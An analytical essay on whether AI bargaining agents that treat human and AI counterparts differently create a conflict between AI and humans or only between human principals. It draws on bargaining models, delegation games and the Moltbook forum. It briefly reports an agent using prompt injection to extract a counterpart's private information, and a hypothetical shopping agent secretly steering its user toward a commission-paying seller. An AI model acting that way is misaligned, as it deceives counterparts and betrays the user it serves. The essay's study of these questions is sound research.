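# Does AI Discrimination Between Counterparts Reduce to Conflicts Among Human Principals?

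## Bargaining agents, their principals and bias by category

AI agents are software systems that pursue a goal over many steps without a person approving each one. Some negotiate prices or other terms for the people who use them. These agents can treat the parties they deal with differently according to what they are, for instance by asking more of a human than of another AI system. It is not obvious whether the conflict is then between AI systems and people, or only between some people and others.

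Suppose Ana has an AI agent sell two identical bicycles for her. She would accept anything above $100 for each, and a bicycle is worth $200 to each of the two buyers, Ben and Chloe. Ben writes his own messages, while Chloe has an AI agent haggle for her, and Ana's agent can tell which is which. It holds out for $170 from Ben but accepts $150 from Chloe's agent, though the buyers differ only in that Ben is a human negotiating for himself.

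The extra $20 went to Ana, so this can be read as a conflict between two people, in which Ben lost out to Ana much as buyers have always lost out to sellers with good representation. It can also be read as an AI system favouring another AI system over a human, which would be a problem for humans in general if many agents did the same. We can't tell from the example which reading is right, because we don't know whether Ana wanted two prices, whether she would keep them if she found out, or whether she earns more with them. If Ben walks away at $170 when he would have bought at $150, the bias has cost Ana $50.

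The bicycle example is invented, but people have already sent agents into similar markets. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 of the AI company's employees let Claude models trade their belongings for a week. Claude first interviewed each employee about what they wanted to sell and buy. The agents then posted listings, made offers and closed deals without asking anyone for approval. In the version of the market whose deals were carried out, they struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees met afterwards to hand over the goods. The agents bargained only with each other, so no one was in Ben's position.

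### Principals, agents and counterparts

In economics, a *principal* is the person or organisation for whom an agent acts. Here, an *agent* is an AI system that makes choices or bargains for a principal. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) similarly describe AI agents as autonomous software that pursues goals for human principals, including by searching, negotiating and transacting in digital markets. A *counterpart* is whoever is on the other side of the deal, human or AI. A *direct bargainer* is a person who deals for themselves. Ana and Chloe are principals, Ben is a direct bargainer, and Ana's agent has two counterparts, Chloe's agent and Ben.

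The principal sets the terms, but the agent does the bargaining, often with different information. *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (Xie, 2026) models a sale in which both sides delegate. The seller may limit discounts or set a revenue target, and the buyer may set a spending cap. The seller's agent estimates what the item is worth to the buyer from customer data, while the buyer's agent may have private facts supplied by the buyer. Both agents can follow the same rule for dividing the gains fairly and still fail to trade, because each applies the rule to its own estimate.

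An agent can also misread the person it works for. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a sequel in which agents traded books, employees ranked ten books, and researchers compared each ranking with the one the employee's agent had formed after a five-minute chat. The two rankings agreed on 61% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. That is decent for a five-minute chat, but what an agent pursues can still differ considerably from what its principal wants.

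A principal's instructions do not always decide the price either. In the earlier market, Anthropic found that telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on prices after it adjusted for the higher asking prices that aggressive sellers chose. The choice of model did have a significant effect. When selling the same item, agents running on Claude Opus 4.5, the stronger of two models, got $2.68 more than agents on Claude Haiku 4.5. When buying, they paid $2.45 less. The median price in the market was $12.

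### The Nash demand game

Ana's agent could have sold to Ben at $150, and Ben could have refused $170. The *Nash demand game*, a simple model of bargaining that John Nash introduced in 1950, helps explain why an unequal price can nevertheless hold. The philosopher O'Connor sets it out in plain language in *If Evolution Favours Fairness, Why Does Inequality Persist?* In the game, two sides each name a share of 100. If the two demands add up to 100 or less, each side gets what it named. If they add up to more, bargaining fails and, in the simplest version, both get nothing. In the bicycle case, the 100 is the gap between the lowest price Ana would accept, $100, and the highest the buyer would pay, $200. A price of $150 divides it 50/50, and $170 divides it 70/30 in Ana's favour.

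A pair of demands is an *equilibrium* when neither side can do better by changing only its own demand. The even split is an equilibrium because a side that raises its demand from 50 to 51 brings the total to 101, which leaves both with nothing, and a side that lowers its demand to 49 gets only 49.

A 70/30 split passes too, because neither side can gain by changing its demand alone. If the side demanding 30 asked for 31, it would get nothing, and if it asked for 29, it would get only 29. The side demanding 70 would likewise get nothing by asking for 71 and one point less by asking for 69. The same is true of every pair of demands that adds up to exactly 100, including 99/1. A bargainer's best demand therefore depends on what it expects the other side to demand, and the rules of the game don't determine those expectations.

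### How labels let unequal splits settle in

In *The Emergence of Classes in a Multi-Agent Bargaining Model*, Axtell, Epstein and Young (2000) ran a computer simulation in which players form their expectations from experience. The players are simple rules with a memory, not AI systems in the modern sense. Each player can demand 30, 50 or 70. The table gives the payoffs, with the row player's share first.

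| | Other demands 70 | Other demands 50 | Other demands 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Demand 70** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 70, 30 |
| **Demand 50** | 0, 0 | 50, 50 | 50, 30 |
| **Demand 30** | 30, 70 | 30, 50 | 30, 30 |

The game has three equilibria: 50/50, and 70/30 in either direction. In each period the program pairs players at random. Each player remembers what its most recent opponents demanded, assumes the next demand will be a random draw from those, and makes the demand with the highest expected payoff. Occasionally, a player picks a demand at random instead.

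A demand of 30 always brings in 30. A demand of 50 brings in 50 unless the opponent demands 70, and a demand of 70 brings in 70 only if the opponent demands 30. Suppose a player remembers 20 opponents. Once nine of them have demanded 70, asking for 50 brings in an average of 50 × 11/20 = 27.5, so the player does better to ask for 30. If none of them has demanded 70, the player does best to ask for 70 once 15 of the 20 have demanded 30, since 70 × 15/20 = 52.5.

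When the players all look alike, this process can settle into one of two states. In the first, everyone expects and demands 50. In the second, which Axtell and colleagues call a fractious state, some players demand too much and others too little, and much of the pie is wasted. Neither state contains classes, since even in the fractious state individual players keep drifting between high and low demands.

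Every player then received a meaningless visible tag, such as light or dark. Both kinds of player had the same memory length and followed the same rule, except that they now consulted only their memories of opponents with the same tag as their current opponent. Each run had 50 players of each kind, with a memory length of 20. Some runs ended with even splits between all players. In another, after 225 periods, players split evenly with their own kind, while dark players demanded 70 from light players and light players asked for 30. The rules were the same in both cases, and only the random starting point and later chance events differed. In a further run, the lower group fared worse, because its members also fell into disputes among themselves while members of the upper group split evenly with one another.

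A *class label* is a mark of this kind that a bargainer can base its demands on. A *discriminatory convention* is a stable pattern that may result, in which one labelled group regularly gets less than another in the same kind of deal. The pattern requires a label, because two players who look alike can't tell which of them is supposed to ask for 70.

O'Connor developed the idea in the book *The Origins of Unfairness* (2019). A later survey, *Why Natural Social Contracts are Not Fair* (O'Connor, 2022), describes a version in which players copy whatever is working for other members of their own group. The two groups again settle on either an even split or an uneven one that favours one of them. No member of the losing group can escape an uneven split alone. A light player who asks a dark player for 50 gets nothing, because the dark player still demands 70. Uneven splits can arise without coercion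 or a difference in power, and no player in these models cares about its group.

How much we can conclude from the result depends on how often such conventions form and how long they last. Axtell and colleagues show that equal splits are the most stable outcome in the very long run, provided that memories are long enough, the population is large relative to memory length, and random demands are rare. But the very long run may be too long to matter in practice. Even with ten players of each kind, escapes from a class system were so rare that they did not try to measure the waiting time systematically.

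The models differ on how often unfair outcomes arise. O'Connor notes that groups in the Axtell model reach the fair outcome more often than the unfair ones, whereas in her own book she finds unfair outcomes highly likely under many reasonable conditions. She also counts *New Insights on the Emergence of Classes Model* (Poza et al., 2011), a detailed replication of the Axtell model, among the studies that support the general picture. It seems safe to say that labels make discriminatory conventions possible and durable, but less safe to quantify how likely those conventions are.

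### Human, other model, copy

When AI agents bargain, three labels for the counterpart matter: a *human* who bargains directly, like Ben; an agent that runs on some *other model*; and a *copy*, which is another running instance of the same model.

The last of these appeared unprompted in Anthropic's first market. One employee had told her agent to buy itself a present for under $5, and it offered $3 for 19 ping-pong balls. The seller's agent expressed delight that the balls were going to "a fellow Claude". Both agents ran on Claude Opus 4.5, so they were copies in the strict sense. It is unclear whether the buyer also got a better price for being a Claude, because every agent in the market was some version of Claude and there were no other buyers to compare with.

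There is better evidence that labels change behaviour, though none of it comes from a deal quite like Ana's. *People escalate against a competitor labelled human* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants competed over 30 rounds and read a description of their opponent. The main finding was that people escalated against opponents labelled human. The researchers estimated the effect of the description separately from the effect of the opponent's actual play, so the label itself accounted for some of the escalation.

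Language models also respond to group labels. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which agents that met repeatedly under visible labels came to trust their own group more, which led to lasting inequality. But it also questions how to read such findings, and one weakness matters a great deal for bargaining. In the usual task, an agent divides ten points between a member of its own group and an outsider and keeps none, so it loses nothing by favouring its group. An agent that overcharges a human buyer, by contrast, can lose the sale.

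Developers have to decide how an agent should treat an AI counterpart. *AI帮你讨价还价？* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic has been asking law firms how agents should negotiate for users, and is weighing how wary those agents should be of other AIs. Some wariness is justified. The same report describes research by Michelle Vaccaro of Harvard Business School, who ran more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents. In one of them, an agent tried to trick its counterpart into revealing private information through *prompt injection*, which hides instructions in text that another system reads.

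The simulation's tags, "light" and "dark", carried no information, but real labels such as "human" and "AI" may help predict how a counterpart will behave, so an agent that responds to them is not necessarily following an arbitrary convention. Unequal prices can also arise without labels. In Anthropic's market, sellers' agents running the stronger model got an average of $24.18 from buyers' agents running the weaker model and $18.63 from those running the stronger one. The weaker agents may simply have conceded more. One therefore has to know that the category caused a price gap before calling it bias by category.

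### The objection

In *Who governs the swarm?*, Baronchelli (2026) expects agents that bargain for people to help set prices and establish conventions, mostly in exchanges that no person will see. A principal can authorise an agent to make a deal, but if one of these conventions worked against humans who deal for themselves, it would be much harder to say who had authorised it.

The objection (*the reduction* for short) is that this still could not be a conflict between AI and humanity, because agents acting for people have no class interests of their own. On this view, any bias they show against humans gives one person an advantage over another, and the real conflict is among human principals. The reduction holds for agents that faithfully serve someone, even if they serve the company behind them rather than the user. It fails for agents whose bias harms the people they act for and for agents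 that nobody owns.

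## The argument that every AI bias is some person's advantage

Suppose the letting agents in a town all charge more rent to tenants who turn up in person than to tenants who send a lawyer. The extra rent goes to the landlords, so the tenants' conflict is really with the landlords, not the agents. Letting agents have fees and careers of their own, which might give them a reason to band together. If AI agents have no such interests, the argument is even stronger for them.

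In full, the reduction runs as follows:

1. An AI agent that acts for someone has no stakes of its own in a deal. The only stakes on its side are its principal's.
2. A group can have class interests only if its members have stakes of their own.
3. So AI agents that act for people have no class interests, and cannot be one side of a conflict of interests.
4. When such an agent gets more from human counterparts than from AI counterparts, the gain goes to its principal, and so to some person or group of people.
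5. So the conflict is between the humans who gain and the humans who lose.

The argument applies even if the bias is common, large and unfair. If a million agents were biased, a million principals would have an advantage. If agents had a convention of discriminating against everyone who bargains directly, people without agents would lose to people with agents, which is still a conflict between humans. Someone who accepts the reduction can therefore agree that Ben has a serious complaint but deny that it is against AI.

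This argument is a reconstruction. The authors discussed below defend claims close to its first premise but do not draw its conclusion. The second premise depends on what "class interest" means. The simulated players formed classes without caring about their groups, which is a reason to doubt that class interest matters much.

### Where an agent's goals come from

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson comes nearest to stating the first premise. *Robots Should Be Slaves* (Bryson, 2010) argues that people should regard robots as servants they own, not as companions or persons. Her "robots" include digital assistants, which she expected to buy goods and services online. She writes that such an assistant has a motivational structure but inherits it from its user's goals. If a robot has no goals except those it takes from its user, there is a case for treating it as an extension of that user. She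 also holds that a tool's operator ordinarily deserves the credit for its benefits and the blame for its damage, though the manufacturer may be to blame for a malfunction.

Together, these claims come close to saying that Ana's agent is Ana, as far as Ben is concerned. But Bryson was not writing about bargaining or class interests, and her thesis is partly a recommendation. In her blog post *clones should not be slaves* (2015, updated 2016), she agrees that nobody should own a moral subject, meaning a being to whom we have moral obligations. Since we will own whatever we manufacture, she concludes that we should not manufacture moral subjects. Builders may ignore this advice or fail to follow it.

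Her claim that we determine a robot's goals is also too weak to support the reduction. She counts indirect ways of determining them, including specifying how the robot acquires its intelligence. In this sense, a developer that trains a model on a huge body of text determines the model's dispositions, even if nobody at the company knows what they are. If Ana's agent picked up a habit of being tough on humans from its training data, the habit has a human origin, but Ana may not have wanted it.

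Illingworth (2026), in *AI Agents Do Not Play Games. You Do*, reaches the first premise from another direction, writing that an AI agent has no preferences, no reputation and no fear of getting things wrong, and bears no consequences when it fails. Game theory assumes that every player has something at stake, so Illingworth argues that the framework collapses when one player has nothing to lose. A defender of the reduction would agree that the agent has no stakes but deny that the framework collapses, because the agent's principal still has something to lose.

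The claim that agents have no preferences is stronger than the reduction needs, and it is probably false in the game theorist's sense. In game theory, a utility function is only a compact description of what a player would choose, so an agent that reliably takes $170 over $150 has one, whether or not it cares about anything. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) makes the related point that developers build agents to achieve objectives, which is also how economists model people, although the methods of building agents can make their behavior depart from economic theory. It therefore helps to describe what an agent pursues separately from what its principal gets.

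### The delegation game

*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) provides a model that does this. A delegation game has three parts, written (S, u, û). S is the set of all combinations of strategies that the agents can play; the principals make no moves. For each combination, u assigns every agent a number representing what that agent pursues, and û assigns every principal a number representing how well that person does.

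This model can easily represent bias, because a strategy can depend on the counterpart's label. "Demand 70 from humans and 50 from AI agents" is one strategy, and "demand 50 from everyone" is another.

Sourbut and colleagues illustrate the game with two self-driving cars that each take either the motorway or a beachfront road. The cars slow each other down if they take the same route. Each cell lists the first car or passenger first.

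| First car, second car | Cars' utilities (u) | Passengers' payoffs (û) |
|---|---|---|
| Motorway, motorway | 3, 3 | 2, 3 |
| Motorway, beachfront | 6, 2 | 3, 3 |
| Beachfront, motorway | 2, 6 | 4, 6 |
| Beachfront, beachfront | 0, 0 | 3, 0 |

Each car does better on the motorway whatever the other car does, so both take it, and the passengers get 2 and 3. But the first passenger prefers the scenic route. If the first car had taken it, the passengers would have got 4 and 6.

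To measure how well an agent matches its principal, we first have to put the two sets of numbers on a common scale, since the same preferences can be written with larger or smaller numbers. Sourbut and colleagues subtract a constant from each utility function and divide the result by its overall size. The *individual alignment* of agent i is then

IAᵢ = 1 − ½ × (distance between the rescaled ûᵢ and the rescaled uᵢ).

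The car example uses a simple version of the distance, the largest gap between the car's and the passenger's rescaled utilities for any one outcome. Going down the table, the first car's utilities are 0, 1, −⅓ and −1, and its passenger's are −1, 0, 1 and 0. The largest gap is 4/3, so the alignment is 1 − ½ × 4/3 = 1/3. The second car's alignment is 5/6. Under the general definition, alignment is 1 exactly when agent and principal have identical preferences, and 0 exactly when their preferences are opposite.

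Now suppose every agent has an alignment of 1. Each agent's utility is then a *positive affine transform* of its principal's, which means that

uᵢ = aᵢûᵢ + bᵢ, with aᵢ greater than 0.

The number aᵢ changes the unit, as in a switch from dollars to cents, and bᵢ moves the zero point. A combination of strategies s is an equilibrium for the agents if, for every s′ that results when one agent i switches alone,

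uᵢ(s) ≥ uᵢ(s′).

Substituting for uᵢ on both sides gives

aᵢûᵢ(s) + bᵢ ≥ aᵢûᵢ(s′) + bᵢ.

We can subtract bᵢ from both sides and divide by aᵢ, which is positive, to get

ûᵢ(s) ≥ ûᵢ(s′).

This is the condition for s to be an equilibrium among the principals if they chose the strategies themselves. Every step can be reversed, so the agents' equilibria are exactly the principals' equilibria. Sourbut and colleagues use this fact in one of their proofs. It also holds for randomised strategies, because the same substitution works for expected utilities.

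This supports the reduction, because a faithful agent adds no interest of its own. If the agent's best reply to everyone else is to charge humans more, then its principal, with the same options, could not have done better by charging everyone the same.

Identical preferences are a demanding standard, however, because they must cover gambles as well as certain outcomes. Suppose Ana will accept no less than $100 for her bicycle, and her agent can either sell it now for $150 or hold out for $170 with an 80% chance of success. Her gain over her minimum would be $50 or $70. An agent that maximises her average gain will hold out, since 0.8 × $70 = $56, which is more than $50. If Ana dislikes risk, and her satisfaction grows with the square root of her gain, she would prefer the certain sale, because √50 ≈ 7.1 while 0.8 × √70 ≈ 6.7. The agent therefore makes a choice Ana would not make, even though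 it ranks every price as she does.

### What matching equilibria leave open

The derivation shows that the two lists of equilibria are the same, but not which equilibrium will occur. The demand game, for instance, has the same three equilibria for faithful agents as for people. People haggling in person might settle on even splits while their agents settle on a convention that leaves human counterparts with 30, and both outcomes would be consistent with the derivation.

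The outcome depends on what the bargainers expect of each other. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo “equilibrium”* argues that researchers should ask what beliefs AI bargainers would plausibly have about one another, rather than what would happen in a Nash equilibrium. The source of those beliefs matters for the reduction. Suppose Ana's agent expects humans to give in because many humans in its training data did. Given that expectation, charging Ben more may well serve Ana. But the expectation didn't come from her, and she might have been just as happy in a market where everyone expected an even split.

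Faithful agents can also reach an equilibrium that is bad for all their principals. Sourbut and colleagues prove this with a prisoner's dilemma. In one version, each principal gets 0.95 if both agents cooperate and 0.05 if both defect. If only one agent defects, its principal gets 1 and the other gets 0. Each agent does better for its principal by defecting, whatever the other agent does, so perfectly aligned and perfectly rational agents both defect, and each principal gets 0.05 instead of 0.95. With other payoffs, the loss can come arbitrarily close to the whole range of possible welfare. In another family of games, the same happens even as the agents' preferences become almost identical.

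This doesn't count directly against the reduction, because the principals would have fallen into the same trap without agents. But it complicates the idea that every bias is somebody's advantage. Each seller's agent might gain a little by holding out against human buyers, while the market's reputation for doing so drives many buyers away. Each seller would then gain from their own agent's bias, given what the other agents do, yet all the sellers could be worse off than if none of the agents were biased. Who gains from a bias therefore depends on what we compare it with.

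Sourbut and colleagues show that agents would escape such traps if they were fully rational, cooperated as well as possible and were perfectly aligned with their principals. The outcome would then be *Pareto-optimal*, meaning that no principal could do better without another doing worse. But there are usually many such outcomes, and they divide the gains differently. The agents maximise the sum of their own utilities, which may weight the principals unequally.

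For example, suppose two agents must choose between an outcome that gives their principals 10 and 4 and one that gives them 6 and 9. The second has the higher total for the principals, 15 against 14. But if the first agent's utilities are three times its principal's, the agents compare 30 + 4 = 34 with 18 + 9 = 27 and choose the first outcome. Both agents are perfectly aligned, since multiplying by three leaves preferences unchanged. The agents are certain to maximize the principals' total only when the scaling is the same for every principal-agent pair.

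In practice, such weights could come from principals' instructions, exchange rates between goods, or what each side can produce with its resources. Sourbut and colleagues note that none of these has to be fair. An unequal division still sets one principal's interests against another's, as the reduction predicts. But it is harder to describe as something a principal did, because the weights are part of how the agents cooperate, not part of either agent's preferences.

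For our purposes, the model's largest gap is that it leaves out Ben. Every principal has exactly one agent, and only agents act. We can include Ben by treating him as his own agent, with u and û identical, and the proof that the equilibria match still holds. But the proof then assumes that Ben bargains as rationally as the software across from him, which is a strong assumption about an ordinary person buying a bicycle.

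People who bargain for themselves can gain when others delegate to an AI agent. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), people negotiated in groups and decided privately on each turn whether to act for themselves or use an AI tool. They preferred a tool that gave advice, but made the largest gains with one that acted on their behalf. In groups with access to this delegate, even people who did not use it benefited, because they received better offers. The delegate tended to propose deals that left some people better off and nobody worse off. This is evidence about delegation in general, not about bias by label.

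Sourbut and colleagues also leave out agents with more than one principal, such as an agent that answers to both its user and the company that runs it. They suggest extending their work to cover both this case and principals who act for themselves.

### Choosing an agent that wants something else

A principal can have good reasons to pick an agent with different goals, a practice economists call *strategic delegation*. A difference between u and û is therefore not always the defect it has looked like so far. The first premise seems to fail when an agent pursues something its principal doesn't want, because the agent appears to have added a goal of its own, but the principal may have picked the agent for that goal.

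The economist Thomas Schelling described the idea in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). A bargainer can gain from being unable to back down, and one way to arrange this is to send an agent with rigid instructions or different incentives. In Schelling's example, a private citizen's threat to sue over a car accident may not be very believable, since a lawsuit is more trouble than it is worth. An insurance company can make the same threat more effectively because it has a reputation to protect in future cases.

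Ana could do something similar by instructing her agent to treat any sale to Ben below $170 as worse than no sale. Ana herself would much rather have $150 than an unsold bicycle. But if Ben knows about the instruction and knows that she won't change it, his best response is to pay $170, so Ana gets a better price because her agent does not share her preferences. In the demand game, this would leave the 70/30 split in Ana's favour as the only equilibrium between Ben and the agent.

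John Vickers, in *Delegation and the Theory of the Firm* (1985), and Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd, in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (1987), studied the same effect in companies. Suppose two firms make the same product at a cost of $30 a unit, and the price in dollars is 150 minus the total number of units they make. If both firms maximise profit, each makes 40 units, the price is $70 and each earns $1,600. Suppose one owner instead hires a manager who acts as if every unit sold were worth an extra $30. This manager makes 60 units. The rival, knowing the manager won't cut back, does best to make only 30. The price falls to $60, but the first firm's profit rises to $1,800, while the rival's drops to $900.

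The rival's owner can hire such a manager too. When each owner chooses the best bias given the other's choice, each manager acts as if a unit were worth an extra $24. Each firm then makes 48 units and earns $1,152, down from $1,600. Fershtman and Judd found that the useful bias reverses when firms compete by setting prices instead of quantities, so that owners do better to steer managers away from chasing sales.

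All this depends on the other side knowing the agent's goals and believing they are fixed. Ana's choice of a well-known model with a reputation for toughness might sway Ben, but a private prompt that she can rewrite at any moment will not.

A party can also have a reason to release an AI delegate that it doesn't intend to use, because the release can change a regulator's decision. *The Poisoned Apple Effect* (2026) considers a regulator who tries to be fair when choosing the market in which two parties will bargain. In one example, Alice earns 0.49 and Bob earns 0.50. Then a new AI delegate becomes available to both of them, the regulator switches to a different market, and Alice earns 0.52 while Bob earns 0.46. The analysis uses data from more than 580,000 decisions by 13 language models in simulated economic games.

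Cases like these do not threaten the reduction. The agent's goals differ from the principal's, but the principal chose them out of self-interest. The strategic interaction between people then happens earlier, when they choose their agents. Sourbut and colleagues set this stage aside, and their alignment measure does not distinguish deliberate mismatches from accidental ones. Ana's stubborn agent could have exactly the same score as an agent that is stubborn because of a quirk in its training.

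*Agency loss* is a better concept for telling them apart. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) describes it as the gap between the outcome a principal intended and what the system does. Ana's stubborn agent produces no agency loss when Ben pays $170, because she intended that outcome. An agent that acquired its own goals in training might produce a lot. A gap between u and û is therefore a problem for the reduction only when the principal did not choose it.

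### Benefit, control and a claimant

A biased agent must meet three conditions for the reduction to apply to it, and it can meet some without meeting the others. In each condition, the principal is whoever the agent really acts for, who may not be the person using it.

The *benefit condition* is that the biased agent's own principal gains from the bias. We should compare the principal's result with what they would have got if this one agent had ignored the label, with every other agent's goals unchanged and the bargainers free to respond. Their responses matter because a commitment often works by changing what the other side does. For Ana, the condition holds if Ben pays $170 when he would otherwise have paid $150, and fails if he walks away. If he would certainly have bought at $150, holding out for $170 benefits her on average only when the chance of losing him is below 2/7, or about 29%.

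The *control condition* is that the principal chose the bias, or would keep it if told of it. The second half matters because most people will never tell their agent how to treat humans and AI systems. If Ana learned about the two prices and didn't mind, it would be fair to call the bias hers. She might instead be appalled and give up the extra $20, so a bias can benefit a principal and still fail this condition. A bias can also meet the condition while losing her money, if she would keep it because she likes dealing with people who use agents.

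Principals may not be told, however. Kolt (2026) applies the law and economics of agency to AI and warns that the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement may not work well on agents that make uninterpretable decisions at great speed and scale. A person whose agent closes hundreds of small deals a week is unlikely to notice that humans paid slightly more. The control condition therefore often depends on what a principal would say about a pattern they have never seen, and we may have little evidence about that.

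The *claimant condition* is that some human ends up with the gains from the bias. It is weaker than the benefit condition because that human need not be the agent's principal. Suppose Ana's agent could have got $150 from Chloe's agent but accepted $130 because the two agents were copies of the same model. Ana lost $20 and Chloe gained it, so the benefit condition fails while the claimant condition holds. There is still a human on each side, though Chloe may not know she received a favour. If Chloe's agent belonged to nobody and kept the $20 for its own use, no human would gain, and the claimant condition would fail too.

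## Operators and developers behind an agent's bias

A defender of the reduction can point to cases in which AI systems seemed to turn against humans but people were later found to be involved. The best documented is Moltbook, a Reddit-like forum that opened in late January 2026 and admitted only AI agents as members. Some agents posted manifestos declaring humanity obsolete. Others discussed whether they were conscious, founded a religion about crustaceans, or seemed to be inventing a language that humans could not read. Screenshots spread quickly, and Elon Musk called the forum "the very early stages of the singularity".

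The agents on Moltbook were posting rather than bargaining, so nobody lost a deal. But they seemed to take sides against humans as a group, which should not happen if agents that act for people have no interests of their own. Li (2026) argues in *The Moltbook Illusion* that humans were behind most of this behavior.

Researchers at the security company Wiz found Moltbook's database open to anyone. Its records showed that about 17,000 human accounts ran all of the 1.5 million agents the forum claimed, or roughly 88 each. The news site 404 Media found that the same flaw let people post as any agent. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute traced several of the most popular screenshots to human marketing accounts or to posts that had never appeared on the forum.

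### Posting times as a sign of prompting

An agent's owner may or may not have chosen what it wrote. To find out, Li looked at when the agents posted. They ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program that wakes each agent on a schedule, with at least four hours between visits to Moltbook. On each visit, the agent reads what is new and decides whether to post. Its owner can also tell it to post at any time. Li reasoned that an agent left to itself would post at fairly even intervals, and that prompts from a person would make those intervals uneven.

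The *coefficient of variation* measures this unevenness. It is the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts, divided by the average gap. An agent that posts exactly every four hours scores 0. Gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours also average four hours, but their standard deviation is about 5.2 hours, so an agent with those gaps scores 1.3. Li rated accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and accounts above 1 as human-influenced.

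The data covered 55,932 agents over two weeks, but only 9,838 had posted the five times needed for a score. Li rated 15.3% of these as autonomous and 54.8% as human-influenced. The other 29.9% fell in between.

The security breach gave Li a second source of evidence. Moltbook went offline on 31 January and restarted on 3 February. The restart cancelled every agent's login, so owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Li treats this as a *natural experiment*, an outside event that affects the groups under study differently. In the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% of the accounts that posted had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li describes a 44-hour shutdown, but the start and end times in the paper's methods are about 68 hours apart.

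Li also traced six viral themes. For each, the table shows the timing of the first account to raise it, how many times more common it was before the breach than after the restart, and Li's verdict on its origin.

| Theme | First account's timing | Before ÷ after | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | Irregular | 2.5 | Probably human |
| Crustacean religion | Irregular | 2.9 | Probably human |
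| Cryptocurrency | Irregular | 2.5 | Probably human |
| Hostility to humans | Ambiguous | 7.2 | Probably human |
| Talk of "my human" | Unclassified | 3.9 | Forum's own suggestion |
| Secret language | Unclassified | 1.6 | Mixed |

None of the six began with a clearly autonomous account. This supports the reduction, but the timing evidence is weaker than it looks.

One problem is that an agent can post irregularly without human intervention. Suppose an agent wakes every four hours and posts with probability p each time, independently of what it did before. Over a long run, its score is √(1 − p) on average. If it posts half the times it wakes, it scores about 0.71, and if it posts a tenth of the times, about 0.95. Both scores are in the ambiguous range.

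The shutdown could also have distorted the scores. An agent that posted every four hours for the whole two weeks, except while the forum was offline, would have about 66 gaps of 4 hours and one of 68 hours. The average gap would be about 5 hours and the standard deviation about 7.8 hours, so this regular agent would score about 1.6 and count as human-influenced. Li discarded gaps shorter than a second but does not mention removing those left by the shutdown. If Li kept those gaps, the 54.8% is too high, though only because of accounts that posted both before and after the shutdown.

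Li's account of the restart is also inconsistent. Li writes in one place that irregular accounts returned first because scheduled agents had to wait for their owners to notice the outage, and in another that scheduled agents returned first because they did not need reconnecting. Li uses the second explanation to account for the 47.9% of active accounts that rated as autonomous between 3 and 6 February. If every agent needed its owner to reconnect it, an early return shows that the owner was paying attention, not that the owner was writing the posts.

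Even accurate scores would show only whether an owner prompted a post, not where its content came from. An owner can tell an agent to post immediately but leave the subject to the model, so a hostile manifesto might originate with the model. An owner could also fill the file describing an agent's personality with contempt for humans, and the agent could then post manifestos exactly on schedule without being prompted. Li acknowledges that the study had no posts of known authorship against which to check the method.

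The evidence on hostility to humans is mixed. The first account to post about it scored 0.88, so its timing is little evidence either way, and Li's verdict rests on the theme's sharp decline from 0.43% of posts to 0.06%. But talk of "my human" also declined almost fourfold, and Li attributes that theme to a list of topics the forum suggested to agents, so a decline alone doesn't prove that owners had been pushing a theme. Better evidence comes from 118 posts with the same text, "Karma for Karma - AI Agents United - No more humans", all from accounts with very irregular timing. Karma is the forum's measure of popularity, so these posts look more like someone's attempt to get upvotes than hatred of humanity.

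I give more weight to the ownership records than to the timing. The records make a hostile post on Moltbook poor evidence of a hostile AI, because a person could easily have written or ordered it, but they don't show that a person did so every time. They are also mostly relevant to the control condition. Some owners may have benefited, since one joke cryptocurrency rose 1,800% amid the excitement, but Li does not trace who made the money.

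### A shopping agent with three principals

Someone looking for the human behind a Moltbook agent would start with its owner. Commercial agents usually have more people behind them. A *developer* trains the model, an *operator* builds a product on it, and a *user* asks the product to do something. All three can be principals of the same agent, and they may want different things from it.

Suppose Chloe asks the agent in a shopping app to find her a bicycle lock. Two shops sell equally good locks, and each shop pays $30 per lock. Dora runs one shop, answers messages herself and charges $40. The other shop sells through an AI agent, charges $48 and pays the developer of Chloe's agent a $5 commission on each sale. Chloe's agent recommends the $48 lock, and she buys it.

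| | If Chloe buys from Dora | If Chloe buys from the partner | Effect of the bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chloe | pays $40 | pays $48 | −$8 |
| Dora | earns $10 | earns nothing | −$10 |
| Partner shop | earns nothing | earns $13 | +$13 |
| Developer | earns nothing | earns $5 | +$5 |

Suppose the developer trained the agent to prefer shops that pay commission. An onlooker would see an AI agent favour another AI agent over a human with a better offer, but the agent was acting for the developer, which chose the bias and earned $5 from it. The benefit condition seems to fail if Chloe is the principal, because she asked for help and ended up $8 worse off. With the developer as principal, the benefit and control conditions hold. The claimant condition holds too, because the money ends up with the people who own the two companies. Chloe and Dora therefore have a conflict with those people, not with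 AI systems.

This reasoning is fair. Mortgage brokers and financial advisers have long steered clients towards whoever pays them commissions, and we can explain this without a theory of brokers as a class. If the app's operator had signed the deal with the shop and written the instruction, the same reasoning would apply to the operator.

But it changes what the conflict is about. Ben's opponent was on the other side of the deal, while Chloe's was on her own side. Dora could not have won the sale by bargaining better, because she already had the better offer. A rule requiring the agent to disclose commissions might have helped Chloe and Dora, but it would not have helped Ben.

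The commission's existence also doesn't prove that it caused the recommendation. The developer could test this by ending the commission and changing nothing else. If the agent then recommends Dora's lock, the commission was the cause. If it still recommends the shop with the AI seller, the cause was something else, perhaps a preference for sales copy that resembles the model's own writing, and the $5 was a windfall. The developer might well keep the windfall after finding out about it, and the control condition would then hold after all. Chloe can't run this test. She sees one recommendation and may never learn that Dora's shop exists.

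### Whose instructions come first

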